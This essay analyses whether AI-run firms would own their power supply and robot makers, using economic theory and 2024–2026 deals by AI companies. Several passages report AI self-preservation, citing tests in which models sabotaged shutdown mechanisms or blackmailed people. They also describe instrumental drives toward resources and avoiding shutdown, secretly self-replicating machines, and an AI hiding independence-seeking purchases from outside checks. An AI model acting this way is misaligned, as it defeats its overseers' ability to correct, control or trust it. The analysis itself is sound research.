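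In *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* (1981), Yakov Amihud and Baruch Lev argued that managers may also buy unrelated businesses to protect themselves. Shareholders can spread their risk by owning shares in many companies, but a manager's job and reputation depend on one. Buying unrelated businesses makes that company's profits steadier and the manager's job safer. Amihud and Lev found that firms without a dominant shareholder to restrain the managers made more of these purchases, though other researchers later disputed the result.

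Wanting size or safety gives a manager no special reason to buy suppliers. A manager who wants size can buy any business, and one who wants safety should avoid businesses that would suffer at the same time as the company. If a data-centre company owns its power plant and demand for computing collapses, both lose value.

### What would replace pay and prestige?

An AI manager has no salary or career to protect, but the goal people give it could distort its decisions as pay distorts a human manager's, by rewarding size as well as profit. Skyfall's plan in July was to double a company's revenue within six months. A business with $1 million in revenue could meet that target by buying another business of the same size, whether or not the purchase was worth its price. If the second business was a supplier, its sales to its new owner would no longer count as outside revenue. An AI with a revenue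 target would therefore prefer suppliers with many other customers, which are the least useful for independence. Luna's goal of making a profit does not create this bias.

Training could also give an AI aims that nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. An AI manager with such tendencies would resemble the manager in Amihud and Lev's theory, because its survival would depend on one firm. The tests were artificial, though, and Hadfield and Koh also cite research that casts doubt on whether today's models have stable preferences.

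Shareholders may find it hard to check an AI's aims. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects the AIs running a firm to know everything about it, while shareholders know as little as they do now. Shareholders could limit the damage with spending rules like those of Steve-001, or with debt, as Jensen suggested. But a rule that sends large purchases to a human helps only if that human can tell a good purchase from a bad one.

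### Would almost any goal favour owning more?

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things. Almost any goal takes energy and equipment, so an AI that proves theorems and one that sells tea could both usually achieve more if they had more of them. Neither could pursue its goal after somebody turned it off or its electricity failed. On this view, any supplier that could refuse to renew a contract threatens the AI's goal, and owning the supplier would remove that threat.

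Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that follow from pursuing a goal effectively, unless something counteracts them. They don't require an AI to feel greed or fear. If he is right, an AI could want a power plant even if its developers never trained it to value ownership or growth.

One objection is that a resource can be useful without being worth its price. Suppose an AI that wants to prove theorems has $500 million. It could buy a power plant, or it could spend most of the money on computers and buy electricity as needed. The second choice would produce more theorems now, so the plant would make sense only if the risk of losing power were large enough to justify years of slower work.

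How far ahead the AI plans also matters. An AI whose task ends in 500 days has no use for a plant that takes fifteen years to pay for itself. Many AI systems work on tasks that last hours or days, and developers can train them to respect limits and accept shutdown. But companies have a reason to want managers that plan further ahead, since these should make more money. That gives developers an incentive to build the kind of system Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

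In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory and found that an agent with randomly chosen goals would tend to leave less to chance and keep more options open later, but would not generally tend to acquire resources. A firm run by such an agent might own a power plant to leave less to chance, although a twenty-year fixed-price contract could serve as well. It might instead rent to keep its options open, because letting a lease expire is easier than selling a plant.

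These objections weaken the argument for ownership more than the argument for security. An AI with long-term plans would have good reason to secure its electricity supply, but it could often do so with several suppliers, a long contract and a backup generator.

### Growth that nobody wants

Firms or machines could also take over more of the economy without aiming to, if those that put more into their own growth outlast the others. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines are "mutants" that multiply faster than they should. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from normal machines, the price system stops directing resources to what people want. In every stable outcome of the model, the mutants take over, machines make only more machines, and human consumption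 falls to zero.

A simplified example without prices shows how this could happen. Suppose there is enough electricity for a fixed number of machines, and each lasts a year. Half of them make goods for people, and the other half make two new machines each, which keeps the number constant. A mutant behaves normally, except that it secretly spends a tenth of its goods-making time copying itself. A hundred normal machines leave 100 successors, but a hundred mutants leave 110, because 50 of them make 100 copies and the other 50 make 10 more.

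If there is room for only some of the new machines and buyers choose among them at random, the mutants' share grows every year. Starting from 1% of all machines, they reach half after about 48 years and 99% after about 96. By then people get about 10% fewer goods. But a new mutant that diverts a fifth of its time to copying would leave 120 successors and displace the others. The process continues until the machines spend all their time on copying.

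If buyers could identify the mutants, they would refuse to buy them and the process would stop. The result also depends on machines making more machines, which today takes a great deal of human labour. Software can copy itself, but each running copy needs a chip that somebody has to make and power.

The model is about machines, but similar selection could act on firms. Suppose some AI-run firms put slightly more of their earnings into power plants and robot factories than their owners would choose, and the owners can't tell. These firms would own a growing share of such assets, even if no AI valued ownership for its own sake. That growth would depend on customers and lenders continuing to deal with them. A firm that diverts money from its products has to raise prices or accept lower quality, and competitors could take its customers before it had grown much.

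### Reasons to rent

Competition would often push a profit-seeking AI to rent. If two firms sell the same computing service and one ties up $500 million in a power plant that saves it nothing, the other can offer lower prices or buy more computers. The pressure is weaker on a firm with few competitors, and such a firm is also more likely to have the free cash flow that Jensen described.

An AI that wanted independence would have another reason to be careful about buying power plants. A plant is easy to find, because it needs permits and a connection to fuel or sunlight, and its owner cannot move it. A court can order it seized, and police can enforce the order. Owning the plant would free the AI from one supplier but leave it exposed to the local government. Money in several banks and software on rented servers in several countries would be harder to seize all at once.

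Suppose owning a $200 million plant saves a firm $10 million a year. If the authorities have a 6% chance of seizing it each year, the expected loss is $12 million a year, so the firm should rent. An ordinary company in a stable country faces almost no such risk and should own the plant. The threat of seizure would therefore mainly deter an AI that expected people to oppose it. Such an AI might own less than an honest one until it could defend its plants or people stopped objecting.

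### How to tell the motives apart

Different motives often lead to the same purchase. If electricity is scarce and outages are expensive, a firm may buy a power plant for profit, size or independence. The most informative purchases are those a profit-seeking firm would turn down, such as buying control of an input that was never scarce at far above the market price.

Suppose the 300-megawatt data centre can buy electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour from any of several sellers, under a contract that lasts as long as a plant would. The firm builds its own plant instead, and electricity from the plant costs $75 per megawatt-hour. The data centre uses 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so the firm pays an extra $39 million a year. If the plant prevents five hours of outages a year, and each hour would have cost $2 million, that saving explains $10 million of the extra cost and leaves $29 million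 unexplained.

An AI that only wanted a larger firm might also overpay, but it would have no reason to favour the inputs its machines need. The table shows what outsiders could expect to see under each motive.

| What the firm does | Seeking profit | Seeking size | Seeking independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a scarce input at a price that its savings justify | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Overpays for a large business that its machines do not need | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
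| Overpays to control a plentiful input that its machines need | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Rejects a cheaper, equally reliable contract in order to own | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Sells its plant when a contract becomes much cheaper | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A single strange purchase would be weak evidence that an AI manager wanted to be independent of its suppliers. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves because it forgot its earlier orders. People also overpay for clean energy to improve their company's reputation, or because they expect a shortage that never comes. A pattern would be more convincing, for instance if a firm overpaid for electricity, then for spare parts and then for repairs, while it bargained hard over everything its machines could do without.

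Outsiders would need to know what the firm paid and which offers it refused, and companies seldom publish either. An AI that knew about the test could also wait to buy the plant until a real shortage made the purchase look like ordinary business.

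## Would an AI-run firm own its power supply?

There is more evidence about electricity than about any other input, because AI companies have run short of it and have tried almost every arrangement between a simple contract and full ownership. People run all of these companies, so their deals are only indirect evidence of how AI managers would act.

### What a data centre needs

A data centre needs power around the clock, wires to carry it and a backup for when the supply fails. Most data centres take their power from the grid and keep diesel generators in reserve. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the American grid has delivered power 99.93% of the time over the past ten years. That leaves about six hours a year without power. Companies that serve customers need roughly this reliability. Training a model can tolerate more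 interruptions, since large clusters of chips break down often anyway.

The hard part of getting power today is connecting to the grid. Before a large customer can connect, planners study which new lines and transformers it would require. Hundreds of developers are requesting connections at once, many for sites they may never build. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts, and 68% of them came from developers who did not yet control the land. A connection can take up to seven years according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, and up to ten according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

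A firm can avoid the wait by generating electricity "behind the meter", which means on its own side of the meter that measures what it takes from the grid. Most firms that do this burn gas. Some of their sites have no grid connection, while the firms expect to connect others later.

An off-grid plant has to do everything the grid would have done. It needs spare machines, so Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, or 286 megawatts, for a site that uses 200. It also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. At xAI's first site in Memphis, power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and the company had to add large batteries.

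### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the 300-megawatt data centre is ready except for its grid connection, which is a year away. Pandey and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that renting out AI computing brings in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At the lower figure, the delay would cost the data centre $3 billion in revenue. A year of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $158 million, roughly a nineteenth as much.

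The firm could build its own plant instead. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the price at about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computers, or $1.5 billion here. In the worst case, the grid connection arrives after a year and the plant becomes worthless. Even then, the firm makes money by building the plant if it keeps more than half of the year's revenue after paying for chips, gas and everything else. The table shows how this depends on the length of the delay and whether the firm can resell the plant.

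| Delay avoided | Extra revenue | Share the firm must keep if the plant becomes worthless | Share it must keep if it resells the plant at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1.5 billion | 100% | 50% |
| 1 year | $3 billion | 50% | 25% |
| 3 years | $9 billion | 17% | 8% |

By September 2026 the case for speed looked even stronger. Holbrook and colleagues wrote that a company selling access to its own models could take in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for the power plant in about 20 days. That figure assumes customers want everything the site can produce. All of these estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about such projects.

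Actual payments suggest that ready capacity is valuable. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in two clusters, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In August 2026 the data-centre company Core Scientific paid about $444 million for a business with contracts for 440 megawatts of grid power, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale. That is about $1 million per megawatt, a fifth of what an off-grid plant costs. A firm that can find a grid connection for sale should buy it before considering a plant of its own, but few connections are available.

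Whether a firm should own its power supply or wait for grid power depends on how much money each megawatt earns. A factory that earned $150 million a year from 300 megawatts would do better to wait.

### What AI companies have done

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 115 gigawatts of gas plants beside American data centres. Of that, 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction, so more than four fifths was still only planned. But operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, as Thomas reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026).

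AI companies own few of these plants outright. The table sorts some of their main deals, from the least ownership to the most.

| Arrangement | Example | Who controls the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract | Nuclear power for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | A power company |
| Rented site with its own plant | OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas | The site's power supplier |
| Rented generators | xAI in Memphis, 2024 | xAI, for as long as it rents them |
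| Contract and investment | Google at Steel River, Arkansas | Google and its partners, depending on their agreement |
| Purchase of generators | Anthropic's 1.7 gigawatts | Anthropic |
| Purchase of a developer | Google and Intersect | Google |
| New plant for its own use | xAI in Southaven, Mississippi | xAI |

The nuclear deals are the clearest cases of firms buying power without owning the plant. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation, its owner, is restarting. Meta signed a twenty-year contract in 2025 for the output of Constellation's Clinton reactor in Illinois, and made further nuclear agreements in January 2026. Amazon's contract with Talen, for up to 1.9 gigawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, runs until 2042. None of the three bought a reactor. Property-rights theory predicts this, because a reactor's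 output depends far more on its operators' skill than on anything the buyer does. Google similarly agreed to buy 396 megawatts of geothermal power from Fervo Energy, with an option on 600 more (Miller, *Google's Vision*, 2026).

OpenAI does not own the power supply at its huge site in Shackelford County. It buys computing there from Oracle, on a campus that the developer Vantage is building. A fourth company, VoltaGrid, generates the power with 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines and sells it under long contracts with guaranteed reliability, much as a utility does. Leases of this kind are common. New Vision's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that the AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had together leased over 10 gigawatts of on-site power by August 2026.

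Google went from contracts to a minority stake to full ownership. It already held a share of Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres together, when its parent company Alphabet agreed to buy the rest. The deal closed on 10 March 2026 for $4.75 billion in cash plus Intersect's debts, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026). The purchase included Intersect's team and several gigawatts of unfinished projects but excluded its operating plants in Texas and California, according to Orrick's *Intersect to be Acquired by Alphabet for $4.75 Billion* (2025). Intersect's main shareholders moved its grid-connected business into a new company, IPX Power.

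Google seems to have wanted people who could build new plants quickly, since a company that only wanted electricity might have kept the working ones. This fits Atalay and colleagues' idea that firms buy others for their know-how. Google also uses other arrangements, such as at Steel River, a solar and battery plant where it is both an investor and a customer, as Conkling and Scott announced in *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever* (2026).

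Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier that had ordered 1.7 gigawatts of generators from Caterpillar but could not pay for them. In September 2026 Anthropic instead agreed to take over the orders and the installation work for $3.4 billion. It did not buy OnePWR or hire its staff, according to Stan's *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (2026). The price comes to $2 million per megawatt, at the top of the range that Pandey and colleagues had given for such engines nine months earlier. Anthropic still depends mostly on others for power. On-site gas plants will supply about a quarter of the capacity across its contracted data centres, and the grid will supply the rest, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026).

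xAI, now part of SpaceX, has gone furthest. In 2024 it opened its first Memphis data centre within months by renting turbines and engines that arrived on trucks. For its second, an affiliate bought a former power station site just across the state line in Southaven, and in March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant there with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Holbrook and colleagues call xAI's approach "full vertical integration". That may be too strong, because Pandey and colleagues report that xAI worked with a rental company, Solaris, to get turbines for both sites. Elon Musk has since bought a turbine company, APR Energy, which Washenko (2026), in *Elon Musk bought a gas turbine company*, thought likely to supply SpaceX's data centres directly.

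### Suppliers respond too

Independent suppliers are also expanding to meet the shortage. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment used inside data centres, agreed in September 2026 to buy UtilityInnovation Group, a specialist in on-site power systems. Vertiv will pay $1.45 billion, plus up to $1.15 billion more if the business meets profit targets (Nordqvist, 2026, *Vertiv agrees $1.45 billion deal to expand onsite power*). VoltaGrid raised $1 billion from investors and agreed to buy Propell, a manufacturer, according to Converge Digest. VoltaGrid is thus itself integrating backward to sell more power to others.

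Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers that had won large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. This resembles the pattern Stigler described, in which firms in a young industry supply themselves until there is enough demand for specialists. In 2024 a company that wanted an off-grid data centre had to assemble its own power plant, as xAI did. By 2026 it could order the electricity from VoltaGrid or one of several competitors.

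### Do the conditions for ownership hold?

Shortage is the strongest reason for a firm to own its power supply. Anthropic's deal for gas turbine generators let it skip a six-year waiting list, according to a Tom's Hardware headline, *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Buying an existing plant is harder to justify because such plants have become much more expensive, according to an investor quoted in Energy Connects' *Private Equity Wins Big by Flipping Gas Plants*. Regulators also object when a data centre takes power that other customers were using. Texas had approved two such arrangements by May 2026, on the condition that the plants return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes when the grid operator asks. A firm that bought one of these plants would therefore not fully control it in an emergency, when it would most want control.

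Asset specificity gives a firm only a limited reason to own its power supply, because much of a modern on-site plant can be moved. An off-grid gas plant does depend on one data centre, much as the coal mines in Joskow's study depended on the power plants beside them, and that dependence would favour ownership. But a truck can carry away a small turbine, and another buyer will want it. One buyer resold a place in a turbine manufacturer's queue for 16% more than the original price. If a deal fails, the supplier loses the foundations, the gas pipe and the permit but can use most of the equipment elsewhere.

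The data centre is more exposed than its supplier. With revenue of $3 billion a year, it loses about $8 million for every day without power, so a supplier that threatened to switch off the engines could demand a great deal. The data centre is usually protected by a contract with penalties, and also by the supplier's concern for its reputation. VoltaGrid has about 7.5 gigawatts of orders to deliver by 2030 and would put them at risk by exploiting one customer.

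A buyer gains less by not owning its power supply when the contract is long. Suppliers and their lenders want long commitments. The cloud company Nebius, for example, signed a ten-year agreement for 328 megawatts of fuel cells. A buyer that has to pay for ten years whether or not it needs the power already bears much of an owner's risk. If it only needs power for a year or two, renting is safer than either a long contract or ownership.

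Some regulations can push a firm towards owning or leasing its generators, while others make a private plant hard to build. In some American states only the local utility may sell electricity to a customer, so a firm that wants on-site power may have to own or lease the generators itself. But under federal law, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of certain pollutants a year usually faces a long review. Even a plant with good emission controls reaches that limit at around 259 megawatts, less than the example data centre needs. The plans for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico used two separate plants in an attempt to stay just below the limit. After more than 7,000 public comments, the applicant withdrew the plans and switched to fuel cells, and a court then suspended the new permit process. Anthropic told investors that on-site power is feasible only in some places, as Hong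 reported in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026). Public pressure also raises the cost of using the grid. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, and part of that cost would otherwise fall on households.

The cost of capital usually favours leaving ownership to a power company. Suppose the $1.5 billion plant lasts twenty years. An owner that needs a 5% return must recover about $120 million a year, or $46 per megawatt-hour, before paying for gas. At a 15% return, that rises to $240 million, or $91 per megawatt-hour. AI companies can often earn more by buying chips, while many investors in power plants accept a steady, lower return.

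Sometimes, though, the supplier cannot raise the money. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in which lenders will not finance a plant until it has a customer, customers will not sign until the developer can promise a delivery date, and the developer cannot promise a date until it has paid deposits on the equipment. A buyer with enough cash can solve this by paying for the equipment, which seems to be what happened with OnePWR. Anthropic could also have lent OnePWR the money or paid for electricity in advance, but it would then have depended on a supplier that was short of funds.

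Together, these conditions give a firm much more reason to have power generated on site than to own the plant. Owning the plant makes sense mainly when no supplier can deliver in time or pay for it.

### A temporary shortage or a lasting change?

If AI companies build on-site plants only because they are waiting for a grid connection, they should stop relying on those plants once connected. Many developers plan to do this. They call the plants "bridge power" and intend to keep the generators as backup, so they won't have to buy diesel ones. xAI has followed this plan at its first Memphis site. The grid has lasting advantages, because when one of its thousands of plants fails, others can replace the lost power, and each customer needs fewer spare machines. A large plant made of small engines also needs constant maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that 500 engines could need about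 40 services a week.

Shortages of generating equipment have ended abruptly before. In 2001 General Electric shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines, partly because people expected the internet to use enormous amounts of electricity. Then the dot-com bubble burst, the energy trader Enron collapsed, and orders dried up. Banks sold power plants at distressed prices. This history is one reason manufacturers have been slow to build new factories. If demand for AI fell in the same way, companies with short-term rentals would be much better off than those that owned plants.

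There are also good reasons to think on-site power will last. SemiAnalysis forecast in June 2026 that on-site power would supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, because the grid is not growing fast enough. If so, the shortage of grid power could outlast many of the contracts that firms are signing now. Once a firm has paid for a plant, it also has little reason to switch it off. Suppose gas and maintenance cost $45 per megawatt-hour, and building the plant adds $67. If the grid charges $60, the plant was an expensive choice, but the $67 is already spent, so the firm saves $15 on every megawatt-hour by running it. The firm would move to the grid only if the grid's price fell below $45. Musfika Mishi of the research firm BloombergNEF has warned of "fossil fuel lock-in" for a similar reason.

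There is better evidence that the plants will last than that AI companies will keep owning them. The SemiAnalysis forecast is about where data centres will get their electricity, and an independent supplier could provide most of it. An AI company could also sell its plant to a power company and sign a contract to keep buying the output, which would free its capital while the plant kept running. The boom is too recent to show how often owners will do this. Still, the growth of independent suppliers makes it easier every year, and AI companies have used contracts more than ownership even during the shortage. Many of the plants will probably stay, but AI companies will probably own a smaller share of them if the shortage eases.

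### What an AI-run firm would do at these prices

A profit-seeking AI-run firm would probably act much as today's AI companies do, looking first for a site with a grid connection and then for a supplier that could generate power on site. It would buy generators only if suppliers were too slow or too short of money, and it would keep its place in the queue for the grid. No AI manager has ever faced this decision, so this prediction is inferred from the prices and from what human-run companies have done.

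An AI-run firm might own more of its power supply simply because it had trouble getting long contracts. Lenders want a plant's customer to be a company they trust to pay for ten or twenty years, and an AI-run firm would have no record of doing so. Under Delaware's proposed programme, an AI company could not even be sure of existing in its current form after 30 months. Without a long contract, the firm would have to pay in advance, rent generators for short periods or buy its own plant. If it bought a plant, outsiders could wrongly conclude that it wanted independence.

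If the firm did want independence, it would differ most from a profit-seeking firm after the shortage ended. A profit-seeking firm would decide whether to keep its plant by comparing the grid's price with the plant's running costs, and would count what it could get by selling the machines. A firm seeking independence would keep the plant even if grid power were cheaper. At a grid price of $35 per megawatt-hour and running costs of $45, that would cost the 300-megawatt data centre about $26 million a year, plus whatever a buyer would have paid for the plant.

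Independence would also change the choice of fuel. Gas engines are quick to install, but they need a continuous supply of gas. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity, and that it will bear the fuel costs itself at some of its planned sites. A company that replaces the grid with gas engines has mostly exchanged one supplier for another. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, although an off-grid site that relies on them needs extra equipment to detect and safely cut off short circuits. Google builds very large solar and battery projects but keeps those sites connected to the grid. A firm seeking independence might also keep the connection, but it would buy enough panels, batteries and spare parts to manage without it.

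## Would it own its robot makers and its builders?

For now, people do most of the work of repairing generators and building data centres. An AI-run firm would need robots if it wanted to depend on fewer people, and more buildings if it wanted to grow. Several large companies have bought or started robot makers, but companies that need large buildings nearly always hire a contractor.

### What ties a robot's software to its body

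A program learns to pick up a glass using one particular hand's cameras, touch sensors and motors. If engineers move a camera or change the grip, some of the training may no longer apply. Better software can also make up for a simpler hand, so it helps to design the two together. A worn gear also changes how an arm moves, and a technician who knows both the gear and the program will find the fault sooner.

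Much of the training data comes from robots at work. Amazon's Robin arm lifts parcels off a conveyor belt with suction cups, and Amazon's engineers trained a model on records of its grasps. The model succeeded 93.73% of the time, against 92.28% for the best conventional method. Over slightly more than a million picks, that meant about 16,500 fewer failures, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Łysoń reports in *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (2026) that Amazon now wants to use data from its million robots to train new ones.

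Property-rights theory favours a single owner for a robot's body and software, because each is worth much less without the other. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, acted on this view in 2025 when it ended its collaboration with OpenAI. Its founder, Brett Adcock, argued that the company couldn't outsource its robots' AI, just as it couldn't outsource their hardware.

The need for data can also favour an independent maker. If ten customers each run 1,000 robots, a maker that serves them all can learn from 10,000 robots, while a customer that makes its own robots learns from only 1,000. This works only if the customers agree to share their data, and those that compete with each other may refuse.

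Scale is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a robot programme costs $1 billion a year however many robots it makes, each robot costs another $30,000, and outside makers charge $50,000. Making robots in-house would then save money only above 50,000 robots a year. A company with ten data centres might want 5,000 robots and replace a fifth of them each year. If it made only those 1,000 replacements a year, the fixed cost alone would be $1 million per robot.

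Factories may not need many general-purpose robots either. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that mass production works best with chains of simple machines that each make one motion. If such a machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, a dollar spent on the chain produces 1,000 times as much. Drexler expects AI to matter most in designing these machines together with their products. Data centre repairs vary too much for such a chain, so a firm might use general-purpose robots for maintenance but buy them from a factory that uses very few.

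### Amazon and Kiva

Kiva Systems made low robots that slid under shelving units and carried them to warehouse workers, who no longer had to walk the aisles. In 2012 Amazon agreed to buy the company for about $775 million in cash. Kiva said it would go on selling to other retailers, but Amazon soon took everything Kiva made, according to Robohub's *Filling the void left by Kiva Systems’ 2012 acquisition by Amazon* (2016). In 2015 Amazon renamed the company Amazon Robotics.

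One of Kiva's customers was Quiet Logistics, which ships clothes for fashion brands from warehouses near Boston. It had 200 of the robots, which cost $25,000 each, and more than 5,000 shelving units that Kiva had built for them. *Locus Robotics* (Wulfraat, 2016) recounts that after Amazon took over Kiva, Quiet could not expand the system and Amazon planned to end support for it. No other company sold anything comparable. Quiet's chief executive had half-joked to his board that they would be in serious trouble if Amazon bought Kiva, according to the Star Tribune.

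The head of Locus Robotics said in FreightWaves' *Quiet Logistics spinoff growing Robotics as a Service business (with video)* that Quiet's managers could do without robots, buy different ones or build their own. They chose to build and created Locus, which became a separate company and sold robots to others. According to Contreras in *Kiva Systems Founders Share Company's Story at Robotics Invest Event in Boston*, former Kiva employees started 6 River Systems, and Geek+ and Fetch Robotics appeared around the same time. The first replacements were ready about four years after the purchase. Quiet had integrated backward because the market had failed to meet its needs, and specialists then took over the work, much as Stigler's theory predicts.

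Amazon's motive is harder to establish. An Amazon executive estimated that the robots had cut operating expenses by about 20%, and Deutsche Bank put the saving at $22 million for one new warehouse. At that rate, 35 warehouses would save as much as Amazon had paid. But Amazon could have had much of this saving as an ordinary customer, so what it gained from ownership was getting robots first, paying no markup and keeping them from rivals. SCDigest reported that Amazon's own warehouses were growing too fast for it to sell robots to anyone else, which suggests a shortage. If Amazon had instead stopped selling to shut out competitors, it would have looked the same from outside, since they had no other supplier.

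Either way, Kiva ended up supplying only its owner, which was rare among the American plants that Atalay and colleagues studied. The episode also shows that a competitor can buy a supplier that has kept its promises for years, a danger that long contracts and good relations do not remove. A cautious customer could insist on a right to the drawings and source code if support ends.

Amazon is adding robot production sites in Texas and Indiana, but it still employs more than 1.5 million people. Most of its robots carry things, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp parcels or products, according to 具身志 (2026), in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*. One of them, Vulcan, takes products from crowded shelves. In early 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. But it passed 19.4% of requests to people without trying them, because it could not plan a way to reach the product, so it completed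 only about 73% of all requests. Amazon has improved its arms since then and expects to more than double their number in 2026.

Owning the robot maker does not guarantee good robots. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. According to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon had stopped using the system by February 2026, though it kept the underlying technology.

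### SoftBank and ABB

The Swiss company ABB, which makes electrical and industrial equipment, owned one of the world's largest makers of industrial robots. It planned to list the robot business as a separate company because, it said, the business had few technologies or customers in common with its other divisions. Then SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, offered $5.375 billion for it.

That was about 19 times the division's operating profit in 2024. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025) presents the purchase as part of a strategy that covers AI chips, robots, data centres and energy. SoftBank already had stakes in several robotics companies, including Skild AI, a robot software developer. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in June 2026 that the group had begun mass-producing robots, according to 东方财富网's *软银机器人已开始量产 拟今年完成收购ABB机器人业务* (2026).

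All this resembles what a firm would buy if it wanted physical autonomy, but the ABB deal looks more like a bet that robots will become more valuable than an attempt to secure a supply of them. ABB sells its robots to manufacturers around the world, and SoftBank has so far given no sign that it would keep them for itself. SoftBank would also take on about 7,000 employees.

In November 2026 China forbade SoftBank to buy the division's Chinese business. China is the division's biggest market, and the ban put the whole sale in doubt. Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials feared data from robot production would leave the country and be used to train foreign AI models, possibly including OpenAI's. SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI. The data that makes a robot company attractive to an AI firm can therefore lead a government to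 block the sale.

### Tesla's humanoid

Tesla chose to build its own humanoid robot, Optimus, which is meant to do many kinds of physical work. Tesla designs both the body and the AI. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was making several hundred a week by September 2026, but the hands broke, suppliers could not keep up, and the AI did not cope well with unfamiliar tasks.

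A month later Tesla announced that the first robots of mass-production quality had left its line in Fremont, California. It gave no figures for output or orders (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and produce training data. At 400 a week, that would take 25 to 50 weeks.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, does not expect to deliver any Optimus robots to other companies until late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, adds that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face similar obstacles. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* reported Musk's latest target date for large-scale production. Tesla has designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, which is about fifty times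 a rate of 400 a week.

Tesla's Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and Musk admits the slowest supplier will determine how many robots Tesla can make. Tesla owns the design and the assembly line but still depends on the companies that make the parts. An AI-run firm that bought a robot maker would inherit the same dependence.

In January 2026 Google DeepMind instead agreed to supply AI models for Atlas, the humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, which the carmaker Hyundai controls. So an AI company can work closely with a robot maker, and learn from its machines, without owning it.

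### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect demand for robots to grow so fast that today's markets would be a poor guide. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI can do human mental work cheaply, physical work becomes the scarce input. Firms would then want much more of it, and robots that build robots could eventually supply it at an accelerating rate. They call their work a rough research note.

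Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do most of the physical work at first. An AI could watch each worker through a phone's camera, give advice and coordinate the whole site. They guess that this would double the output of the average worker and that better management would triple the output of the average firm. If people who lost office jobs moved into manual work and doubled the number of manual workers, output would rise twelvefold (2 × 3 × 2), which they round to ten. This stage needs no new robots, but it ends when people cannot work any more efficiently.

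Robots would then take over the physical work. To estimate how fast their number could grow, Davidson and Hadshar start with a humanoid that costs $100,000. A human labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which lengthens this to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour in the factories shortens it to about a year. A second method, which compares the value of American factories with what they produce, gives a similar answer. In a third stage, very small machines might double in number in days or weeks, but this is far more speculative.

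In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, estimates about the same speed using better data. He assumes "AGI", or AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots. His calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017.

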